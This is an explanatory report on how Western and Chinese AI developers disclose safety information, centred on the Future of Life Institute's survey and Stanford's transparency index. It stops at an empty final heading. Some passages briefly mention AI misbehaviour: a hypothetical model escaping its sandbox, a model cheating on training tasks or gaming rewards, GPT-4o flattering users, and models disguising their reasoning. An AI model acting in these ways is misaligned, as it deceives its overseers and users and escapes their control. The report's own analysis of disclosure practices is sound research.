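# Safety Information Sharing Between Western and Chinese AI Developers

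## What safety information is and who receives it

Safety information is what an AI developer knows about the risks of its own models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It includes the results of tests done before release, the precautions the developer takes, and any later discovery that a precaution failed. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to share or is legally required to disclose. Companies in the United States, Europe and China make different choices about what to share, and most Chinese developers publish less than the leading American ones. Disclosure asymmetry is the difference in how much safety information Western and Chinese developers make available, and to whom.

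Governments care about safety information because a model built in one country can help someone attack computer systems in another. Officials who don't know what a developer found also have to guess how dangerous a rival country's models are and how carefully its companies handle them.

### The four kinds

Test results are findings about what a model can do or tends to do. For example, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, it reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

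Safety practices are what a developer does to limit risk. For example, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training data while keeping the model's general coding skills.

Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or nearly did. In one hypothetical example, during a test, a model escapes the isolated computer meant to contain it and starts probing a stranger's website.

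One category of safety information covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and their fixes. The best-known kind of vulnerability is the jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. The fix might be further training or a filter that catches the wording.

Different kinds of safety information should be handled differently. Publishing a jailbreak before a fix exists gives attackers a working method. An incident report, however, loses value with each week of delay, because another company may be about to make the same mistake.

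Company announcements often mention a safety practice without giving details. Meta said it had built "strong safeguards" into a model it launched in October 2026, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba's newest flagship came with upgraded security measures. Neither description includes what the company measured. Moonshot went further by also publishing the score of a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, which was 90.5%. The two scores show the size of the effect Moonshot claims. The effect is modest (the model with the measures still beat its predecessor at hacking), and nobody outside Moonshot has verified either score.

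### The four recipients

A developer can share safety information with the public, its own government, other developers, or foreign governments. Publishing it reaches all of them, but also attackers. Private channels matter mostly for information that would cause harm if published, or that a company considers too embarrassing or too valuable to release.

A company can share safety information with one recipient and withhold it from another. It could give its own government the full results of testing its model for biological weapons risks, but publish only one reassuring sentence about the results. It could also warn a competitor about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models without telling any government official. Foreign governments are usually in the weakest position to obtain information because their laws have little power over the company, even though their citizens may use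 its model every day.

Researchers can reach different conclusions about a developer's openness depending on which information they use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, has relied on information that developers supply directly. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used only what anyone can find online, on the grounds that regulators and users have to work with that in practice. A developer that answers researchers' questions at length but posts little on its website would score better on a measure like Stanford's. A claim that a company is open about safety is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what information the company shares and with whom.

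### Frameworks, evaluations and system cards

Most of what the public does get arrives in documents, and three terms come up constantly.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, misuse of biology or escape from human control. Moonshot's hacking test is one of these, and a high score on such a test indicates greater danger. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found.

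Ideally, the framework, the evaluation and the system card fit together. The company commits in advance to, for example, restricting access to any model that can break into well-defended networks without help. It then evaluates each new model, compares the result with that threshold, and reports both in the system card. Without the framework, readers have no threshold to compare the score with. Moonshot did state an aim alongside its results, which was not to release open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This partly serves as a framework, but readers would still need to know how the company locates the frontier and what it would do with a model beyond it.

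System cards vary enormously, and no authority has set requirements for their contents that every developer follows. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five Western models from 2025, all of which now have successors. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, including test attacks by several outside organisations, assessments of biological risk and tests for deception. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 described the system as a whole in the most detail, including whether the model games its training rewards. Google's for Gemini 3 covered safety, training data and architecture. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on what the model refuses and how well it withstands attack, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the environmental footprint as well as safeguards.

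Model cards for less prominent models contain less detail. The same researchers read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and performance scores. About 65% included some information on safety evaluation, but it was often superficial.

They also scored 50 models automatically. Three language models voted on whether each model's public documentation covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Deception scored worst, with the models losing 148 of the 200 available points (four per model). I would treat the exact figures with caution, because language models did the grading and the paper refers to 23 subsections while its scoring table has 36.

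### Open weights, and who releases them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and test. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to the developer's service. Chinese companies and media often say "open source", but for AI that mostly means open weights (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). Developers seldom also share the training data and training code (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

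The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Country | Are its main models open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | No |
| OpenAI | United States | No, though it has released a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b |
| Google DeepMind | United States (the lab is in London) | No |
| xAI | United States | No |
| Meta | United States | Divided: Wonder is closed, Muse Spark Open is open |
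| Mistral | France | Yes (Mistral Large 4) |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes (V4.1-Flash) |
| Moonshot | China | Yes (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 yes, the newer GLM-5.4 not yet |
| MiniMax | China | Promised for its new flagship, M4 |
| Alibaba | China | Flagship Qwen4-Max no, smaller Qwen4 model yes |
| Baidu | China | Some, as of 2025 (Ernie 4.5) |
| ByteDance | China | Some open models, as of 2025 |
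| Tencent | China | Some open models, as of 2025 |
| StepFun | China | Some open models, as of 2025 |

A developer's nationality is now a less reliable guide to whether it releases its weights. A year earlier, Chinese developers generally did and American ones generally did not. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November and then opened a much smaller related model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai says it will publish the GLM-5.4 weights once it has finished hardening the model against misuse, but has set no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. MiniMax has said it intends to open M4, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, but has not yet done so. Mistral has opened its flagship, and DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash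 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use.

The last four rows are the least certain. They rely on Meinhardt and colleagues' December 2025 survey, which lists all four companies as pursuing open models, but a company can do that and still keep its best model closed, as Alibaba now does.

### What the weights leave out

A developer that releases a whole model still has information left to disclose, such as its test results. The released file contains the model's weights, which are the final values of the numbers that training adjusts. When staff test the model, they put questions to it and write down the answers, which doesn't change the weights. If they dislike an answer and retrain the model, the new weights reflect that decision but contain no record of the reason for it.

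The same goes for problems during training. Suppose an intermediate version of a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and the engineers trained it to stop. Someone who downloads the finished model may find that it behaves well, but they cannot tell from it that an earlier version cheated, what the engineers tried first, or whether a related model did something worse.

Anyone with enough computing power can download K3.1 Pro and measure its hacking ability, but some safety information stays with Moonshot. Outsiders cannot rerun Moonshot's comparison, because the download does not include the version that scored 90.5% and the benchmark is internal. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Outsiders would need Moonshot's records, not just the weights, to determine whether its filtering covered the data used to train K3 or only the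 data used in the later stage.

Open weights let outsiders run their own tests without asking permission. This is very valuable, and closed developers do not offer it. The tests produce new knowledge about the model, but they do not give outsiders access to what the developer already knows.

Open weights also make vulnerabilities harder to handle. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can install a fix for every user at once. The Indian Express notes that once people have copied the weights, the developer is less able to update safeguards or monitor how people use the model. The developer then has to rely more on telling those people about the flaw, which also alerts attackers.

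### When a document is missing

If nobody can find the result of any test of whether a capable model helps with biological weapons, the developer may still have published one. Developers scatter their documentation over papers, blog posts and download pages, and Mamirov and colleagues found information about how to use a model under 97 different section names. In their scoring, "absent" means that a search found nothing relevant.

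If the result is indeed not public, the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result to itself, or may have reported the result to a government in confidence. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. In the first case, nobody knows how dangerous the model is. In the second, the developer knows and could publish the result at any time. In the third, some officials also know, but the public and every other government may not.

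DeepSeek's R1 model is a useful warning against guessing. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and put out a technical report two days later. A peer-reviewed account followed later, and by Meinhardt and colleagues' description it included a 12-page safety report. A reader who had concluded in the meantime that DeepSeek had no safety results to show would have been relying on silence, and would have had to take it back. (The later publication does not by itself establish when DeepSeek ran the tests, so the opposite conclusion, that it had been sitting on them since January, would be a guess too.)

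Confidential reports to governments are even harder to verify because they are meant to be secret. An American company that publishes nothing on some risk may have briefed officials in Washington, and a Chinese company may have briefed officials in Beijing. Without a statement from the company or the officials, an outsider has no more reason to assume a briefing in one case than in the other. A reader can check that a company has published nothing, but concluding that it has not briefed officials either requires separate evidence, such as an admission by the company or an account from someone who worked there.

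Researchers can also ask developers directly, as in the AI Safety Index, a repeated survey of leading developers, though not every company replies.

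## The AI Safety Index survey: who answered and who did not

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it grades leading AI companies on safety. Before grading them, it emails them a questionnaire and warns that it plans to publish their answers in full. Western and Chinese developers get the same questions at the same time, so the survey shows which of them will answer when asked.

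### How the index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Its staff chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten by the selection date in April, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators and covers internal and external tests for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms has nine, including safety benchmarks, known incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. Existential Safety concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and Governance and Accountability includes whistleblower protection. Information Sharing, the domain most directly related to disclosure,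 has ten.

The index draws on company documents, press reports, benchmark scores and the survey answers. Seven outside experts received this evidence in June 2026, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert used a written scale to grade companies in the domains closest to their own field. In Information Sharing, for example, a B means a company shares clear information on key safety matters, and a D means it rarely discloses anything meaningful.

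The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a grade mostly on incident reporting while another looks mostly at lobbying. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

### What the survey asks

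The Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire has 35 questions, the total given in the chapter on method. The appendix that reprints the questionnaire gives a total of 34. It also lists the number of questions on external testing as six but contains seven. The extra one seems to be a new question about how independent each outside tester is from the company.

Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing. They ask whether the company has a policy protecting staff who report safety concerns, who may receive such reports, and whether any contract could deter a former employee from talking about AI risks.

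In the seven questions on external testing, the institute first asks whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. If it did, the institute asks whether the testers could use a version without safeguards, how long they had, and who decides what they may publish.

Three questions cover internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff. A model that writes code inside the company for months before release could do damage there, so one question is whether outside testers finished before staff began using the model widely.

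The last nine questions are about safety practices more generally, such as whether the company has a written policy of telling an outside authority when a model turns out to be too dangerous to release.

Most questions are multiple choice. The institute asks companies to leave out confidential information and lets them skip any question. The survey therefore measures what a company is willing to tell the public and doesn't cover what it tells its government.

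### Who replied

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No | No |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No |
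| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Only OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey all three times. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not reply in July 2025 but still finished in the top three. Both replied in the next round, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the December edition, credits them with better transparency for doing so. Meta did not answer until 2026, while xAI answered at first but later stopped.

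According to the Future of Life Institute, the first edition of the index appeared in November 2024 and covered six companies. It probably included a survey too, because the July 2026 report describes xAI as failing to submit "for the first time since the first edition". That phrase could mean that xAI answered in 2024 or that it missed that round as well.

### What Z.ai said

The table shows Z.ai's answers from July 2026 beside those of OpenAI, the American developer with an equally long record of replying. The answers marked "apparently" are probably Z.ai's.

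| Subject | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | "No changes since last year", which skips the remaining questions | Public policy, with detailed answers |
| Independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release | None commissioned | Yes, by American and British government institutes and several private organisations |
| Was the released model the version that went through the final safety tests? | Yes | No usable answer in print |
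| Technical safety staff | A "Safety Center" with ten or more people, working on immediate product safety | Several teams, some on longer-term research |
| Written policy of telling an authority about a model too dangerous to release | Apparently yes, a regulator | No |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, still putting it into effect |
| Plan for keeping very advanced AI under control | Yes, but unpublished | Yes, published |
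| Emergency measures | Apparently all five on the institute's list | Described in its own words, including the ability to withdraw a model worldwide |
| Training a copy of the model for dangerous tasks, as a test | Apparently yes, in one area | Not for GPT-5.5, but yes for its open model |

Z.ai's answer on outside testing is the most informative. By its own account, the company had commissioned none, whereas a search of its website could have shown only that it had published no results.

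The answer is narrow, though, because the question counts only testers without financial or governance ties to the company and concerns a single model. It is unclear which model, because the printed questionnaire names GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's flagship while the rest of the 2026 report treats GLM-5 as the flagship. In December, the Future of Life Institute had praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. The answer and the praise can both be true if the earlier evaluators had tested another model or had some tie to the company.

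OpenAI answered "yes" and named the American and British government institutes as testers, along with private organisations such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. Some testers had a version of the model without its usual filters and refusals. But OpenAI also said that a non-disclosure agreement covers pre-release results, that testers need its approval to publish them, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, so the public may not get the full findings of an outside test.

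In the 2026 survey, Z.ai answered the whistleblowing section with "no changes since last year", but the previous December it had ticked "prefer not to answer". Nothing in either edition shows whether it has a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind also replied "no changes" in 2026, but it had filled in the section in December, so readers can look up its earlier answers.

Z.ai does better than OpenAI on one item, if the attribution is right. It appears to have reported a written policy of promptly informing a regulator when safety tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI said that it had no such policy. Yet Z.ai has no published safety framework, so outsiders can't find out where that limit lies or what would trigger the report. Z.ai had promised a framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a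 set of voluntary pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul. (Mistral signed too and hasn't published one either.)

The answers about emergency preparedness differ in how far an outsider can check them. Z.ai apparently ticked every measure: a tested ability to replace a model with an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, a tested ability to tighten safeguards quickly, a live drill within the past year, a written emergency plan with a duty roster, and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. OpenAI ticked none of the boxes and wrote a description instead, but it cited a case from 2025 that users saw for themselves, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the new version flattered users too much. Z.ai may be just as well prepared, but it gave no documents or examples, so an outsider can't check its claims from its answer.

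Z.ai also appears to have reported formal risk rules for its staff's use of models, although these were looser than its rules for public release. It said it logged this use, analysed it for abnormal activity and monitored suspicious outputs live. OpenAI described a system that reviews what its internal coding agents do and raises an alert when they depart from a user's intent. It also admitted that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work.

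One of the more technical questions was whether the company had trained a copy of its model to excel at something dangerous, to find out how much harm a determined user could get from it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can attempt this, so a developer that releases them has a strong reason to try it first. Z.ai had apparently done so for deception and autonomous behaviour but not for biology or cyberattacks, although it may have examined those by other means. OpenAI said it hadn't done so for GPT-5.5 because it doesn't release that model's weights. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, it had run the test for both biology and cyberattacks, and it published the findings.

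Another question listed three principles about the written reasoning that advanced models produce before they answer. Z.ai apparently supported two of them, that people should be able to understand the reasoning and that developers should avoid training that teaches a model to disguise it. OpenAI ticked only the one about disguise. Neither ticked the remaining principle, that companies should disclose how their training has shaped the reasoning, but OpenAI did mention an article it had published in May about a case in which it accidentally trained on such reasoning.

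Z.ai's answers outline a safety programme but do not include the documents behind it. The company said it keeps its plan for controlling advanced AI internal because the field is developing rapidly and the solutions remain uncertain. OpenAI supplied links, names and cases, which gave reviewers more to check and criticise.

### What a reply earns

| Developer | Replied in July 2026 | Overall grade (score) | Information Sharing, July 2026 | Information Sharing, December 2025 |
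|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B+ | A- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | B- | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D | D+ |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | D | C |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D- | C- |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | D- | Not in the index |

The Future of Life Institute grades OpenAI a C overall in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. The C fits the way it converts the other scores to grades. For instance, Anthropic gets a C+ with a score of 2.66, just below the 2.7 points that a B- is worth.

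The five respondents took the top five places, but the first three would probably have ranked near the top without replying. All three publish far more about safety than the other companies do, and two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ranked near the top in July 2025 without replying.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make a better comparison, because both are Chinese, neither has published a safety framework, and only Z.ai replied to the survey. Their overall scores differ by a hundredth of a point. They got the same letter grade in five of the six domains, including a D for Information Sharing. xAI, which also did not reply, got a D in that domain too. In the sixth, Governance and Accountability, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-, even though reviewers cited Alibaba Cloud for retaliating against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

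The scoring partly explains this. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. A company's answers can also affect its scores in other domains, but they help only if it has something good to report. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests, which could hardly raise its Risk Assessment grade. It received an F in that domain, as did Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

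Changes in grades over time don't show whether replying to the survey affects a company's grade either. Meta replied for the first time and rose from a D- to a D+ in Information Sharing, while xAI stopped replying and fell from a C to a D. But Z.ai kept replying and still fell from a C- to a D. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined it.

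A candid answer can also bring criticism, because it gives reviewers something more specific to object to than a non-response would. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for what it admitted about the timing of outside tests, and the institute told the company to assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. OpenAI had also said that no policy required it to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and the institute urged it to commit to doing so.

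DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had disclosed almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found too little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The absence of reports may mean that staff feel safe, or that they don't dare to complain.

Z.ai did gain a friendlier description. The institute called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and mentioned its preparations for incidents and its precautions for internal use, both of which match its survey answers. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral have no entry under "progress highlights", while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply to the survey, has two.

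So the developers that outsiders know least about have little incentive to answer the survey. A company with good practices can raise its grade by describing them, but one with poor practices that answers honestly gets about the same grade as one that doesn't respond, and its failings are published. The survey will therefore tend to attract companies with good practices to report. This makes Z.ai's repeated replies unusual, and they deserve more credit than its grades reflect.

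### How far to trust the index

The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A low grade for Risk Assessment can therefore mean different things. Z.ai's F rests partly on its own statement about outside testing, while DeepSeek's rests on a shortage of evidence. Neither grade measures how dangerous the company's models are.

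The institute also says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which affects Western and Chinese answers alike. For example, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework. An outsider can check that the company published the framework, but not whether its staff follow it.

Another problem is that the institute treats cooperation with itself as a measure of openness. Besides the survey indicator, another of the ten Information Sharing indicators records whether companies endorsed a statement the institute issued in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Signing shows a company's attitude to a policy but doesn't reveal any test results or incidents. This indicator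 favours Z.ai, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few employees signed but no leaders did.

Other indicators in the same domain fit Western companies better. One is whether a developer filed a report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 transparency scheme. None of the three Chinese companies did, and the institute notes for each that it isn't based in a G7 country. Another is whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which an American company with many European customers has more reason to sign than a Chinese company with few. However, Meta is American and did neither, and xAI signed only part of the European code.

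The appendix also contains clerical errors. It has Google DeepMind's reply, which discusses Gemini, in place of OpenAI's reply about whether it released the same version it had tested. This error is minor, but anyone comparing the companies answer by answer needs to watch for such errors.

### The briefing on Chinese regulation

The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for one kind of bias by adding a briefing on Chinese regulation to the December 2025 edition, which it kept in 2026. American companies often publish voluntary promises, while Chinese companies answer more to regulators. A reviewer who looks only for published promises could mistake that difference for a lack of safety work.

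The briefing sorts Chinese rules by how binding they are. National laws and regulations bind companies and can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Local regulations mostly offer incentives such as subsidies. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has met a binding rule. Drafts and policy papers impose no duties, although companies often adjust to them early. Reviewers get a summary of the rules relevant to each domain.

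The briefing helps reviewers understand why a Chinese company might publish little, but it can't show what any particular company does. On serious incidents, the 2026 evidence sheet has the same two paragraphs of Chinese law for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's entry cites its survey answer about notifying authorities, but Z.ai's entry omits its own answer, which was apparently more favourable. Reviewers could have found that answer in the full survey responses, which they also had, but somebody working mainly from the sheet would have seen no difference between Z.ai and the two Chinese companies that didn't answer the survey.

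The Future of Life Institute also changed how it interpreted Chinese companies' compliance between editions. In December it reported that reviewers had commended practices required by Chinese law, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In July it wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than safety leadership. It added that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy against the existential risks of highly advanced AI.

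There is evidence for that criticism. The institute itself says that China has no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI or sets a procedure for assessing them, so a company could comply with the law without addressing those risks. Z.ai's description of its safety staff, who work on immediate product safety, also supports the criticism.

But the institute made the charge in identical words against all three companies, although the evidence about each differs. If Z.ai's survey answers are accurate, it has an internal plan for controlling advanced AI, monitors how its staff use models and has rehearsed an emergency. Those measures may be inadequate, but they aren't complete passivity. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't return the survey, and outsiders don't know enough about what the two do in private to justify the word "entirely".

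Western companies also have legal duties, but the index treats their compliance somewhat differently. Anthropic's entry on incidents describes a published document that explains how the company will meet Californian and European reporting rules. The institute lists this as a commitment by Anthropic, while the Chinese companies' entries describe only the law. The difference is fair as a measure of disclosure, since Anthropic told the public how it intends to comply, but it is much weaker evidence of which company would actually report an incident.

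### What nationality explains

Across the three editions in the table, American developers returned 10 of 15 surveys (counting Google DeepMind as American) and Chinese developers returned 3 of 8. Mistral, the only European company, did not return its one survey. The gap between American and Chinese developers is sizeable, but it rests on very few companies. All three Chinese replies came from Z.ai, and the comparison would change if either DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud decided to reply.

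The gap is also recent. In July 2025, one of the two Chinese companies and only two of the five American ones replied. The gap opened when Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to reply. No Chinese developer had stopped replying, and the only company to stop since then is xAI, an American developer.

Z.ai has more than once publicly told a foreign nonprofit about its weaknesses as well as its strengths, so it is hard to argue that Chinese law or politics prevents a company from answering the survey. Chinese officials might object to particular answers or treat a larger company such as Alibaba differently, but the survey offers no evidence on either point.

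A developer's nationality predicts its grade better than it predicts whether it answered the survey. In July 2026, four of the five American developers scored above a D for Information Sharing, and no Chinese developer did. The fifth American developer, xAI, got a D, and the French developer Mistral got a D-, the same as DeepSeek. The leading American companies are unusually open, and developers outside that group tend to score poorly wherever they come from.

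The survey has also covered only a small part of the Chinese industry. None of the three editions included Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or StepFun, so their absence from the table does not mean they refused to answer.

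## How much Chinese developers publish about their models

A developer that ignores a questionnaire may still publish a great deal about its models, so two groups of researchers have counted what developers disclose in public documents. A team based mainly at Stanford scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, searched documents on 857 Chinese models for any safety results. Both found that Chinese developers publish few safety results, but the Stanford team also found that they publish plenty about how they build their models, in some respects more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

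### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as rules for users and the reporting of misuse. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

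The index covers transparency in general, so many of its points have little to do with safety. A company earns one point for naming the owner of the computers it trained on, the same as it earns for publishing the results of its risk tests.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models. Seven did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It did not score the remaining ten, of which the paper names only nine.

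The paper names five Chinese companies that the researchers contacted, and none submitted a report, while six of the 13 American companies it names did. Baidu and 01.AI declined, Zhipu (now Z.ai) never responded, and the researchers covered Alibaba and DeepSeek on their own, along with four other companies. Z.ai and Anthropic both answered the AI Safety Index survey later that year, so a company's response to one group of researchers is a poor predictor of its response to another.

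For the six companies without reports of their own, the team searched websites, model cards and papers, and a Chinese-speaking author read the documents that were not in English. The team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For Alibaba, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 16 of the 100 indicators, but missed information that they had found on 16 others. The team merged the two sets of findings and sent every company its draft scores for correction, but a zero in the final scores may still sometimes mean that nobody found the right page.

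### Where DeepSeek and Alibaba gain and lose points

DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of its project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The table groups the index's sections and converts their percentages into points. The totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are their 2024 scores (49, 51 and 60) minus the drops that Wan and colleagues report.

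| Subject (points available) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power (26) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Design, access and capabilities (12) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Risks, and safeguards in the model (10) | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Release process (8) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Usage and impact (12) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
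| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules for users and model behaviour (9) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Safeguards for products built on the model (5) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Other (11) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (100) | 32 | 26 | 35 | 46 | 31 | 14 |

DeepSeek finished only three points behind OpenAI, but the two companies earned their points in different areas. In the first two rows, DeepSeek has 14 points and OpenAI has two. DeepSeek had published details such as how long its final training run took and what hardware it used, while OpenAI had published almost nothing of that kind.

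DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar total scores, but DeepSeek discloses much less about safety. Three rows bear most directly on safety: risks and safeguards, monitoring after release, and safeguards for products. Of the 22 points available in these rows, OpenAI earned 17, Anthropic 16, Meta 7, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI 2 each.

Open-weight developers earn some of the design points almost automatically, because they have to describe a model's architecture well enough for people to download and run it. The five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight closed ones on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

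Meta's scores look more like DeepSeek's than OpenAI's. Like DeepSeek, Meta had released the weights of the model that the researchers scored (Llama 4) and had published much more about design than about risk. xAI, also American, had published little about either. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute similarly placed xAI and Meta in one tier with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and said that this tier had major gaps in risk assessment disclosure.

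DeepSeek earned its two points for risks and safeguards by listing the risks it had considered and the safeguards it had added. It got no point for results, which required a company to test for most of the risks it listed and publish the figures when it released the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had done so. Google and Meta had also listed risks but didn't meet that standard. DeepSeek later published a safety report on R1, the model scored here, but it came too late to count.

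Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* explains the score for each indicator, including the zeros. On eight of the indicators for risks, safeguards and release, a company can earn the point by admitting that it does nothing, for example by stating that no outside body tested the model or that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Alibaba got zero on all eight, so it had neither adequately described such measures nor admitted to lacking them.

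### The fall since 2024

Western companies became less forthcoming over the same period. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% (14 of 19) to 30% (7 of 23). One company that declined in 2025 said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four had low totals. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

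The lower participation also reduces scores directly. Companies that write a report for the index often publish information for the first time, and in 2024 they did so on an average of nearly 17 indicators each. DeepSeek and Alibaba submitted no reports, which could explain some of the gap between their scores and OpenAI's. It can't explain the gap with Anthropic, which also submitted no report and has the highest total in the table.

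Some companies disclosed less about their newer models. AI21 Labs published its computing, energy and emissions figures in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Alibaba disclosed how far the training data for Qwen 2 overlapped with the questions used to test it, but did not do so for Qwen 3. A large overlap would mean the model had seen some of the answers. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

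### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

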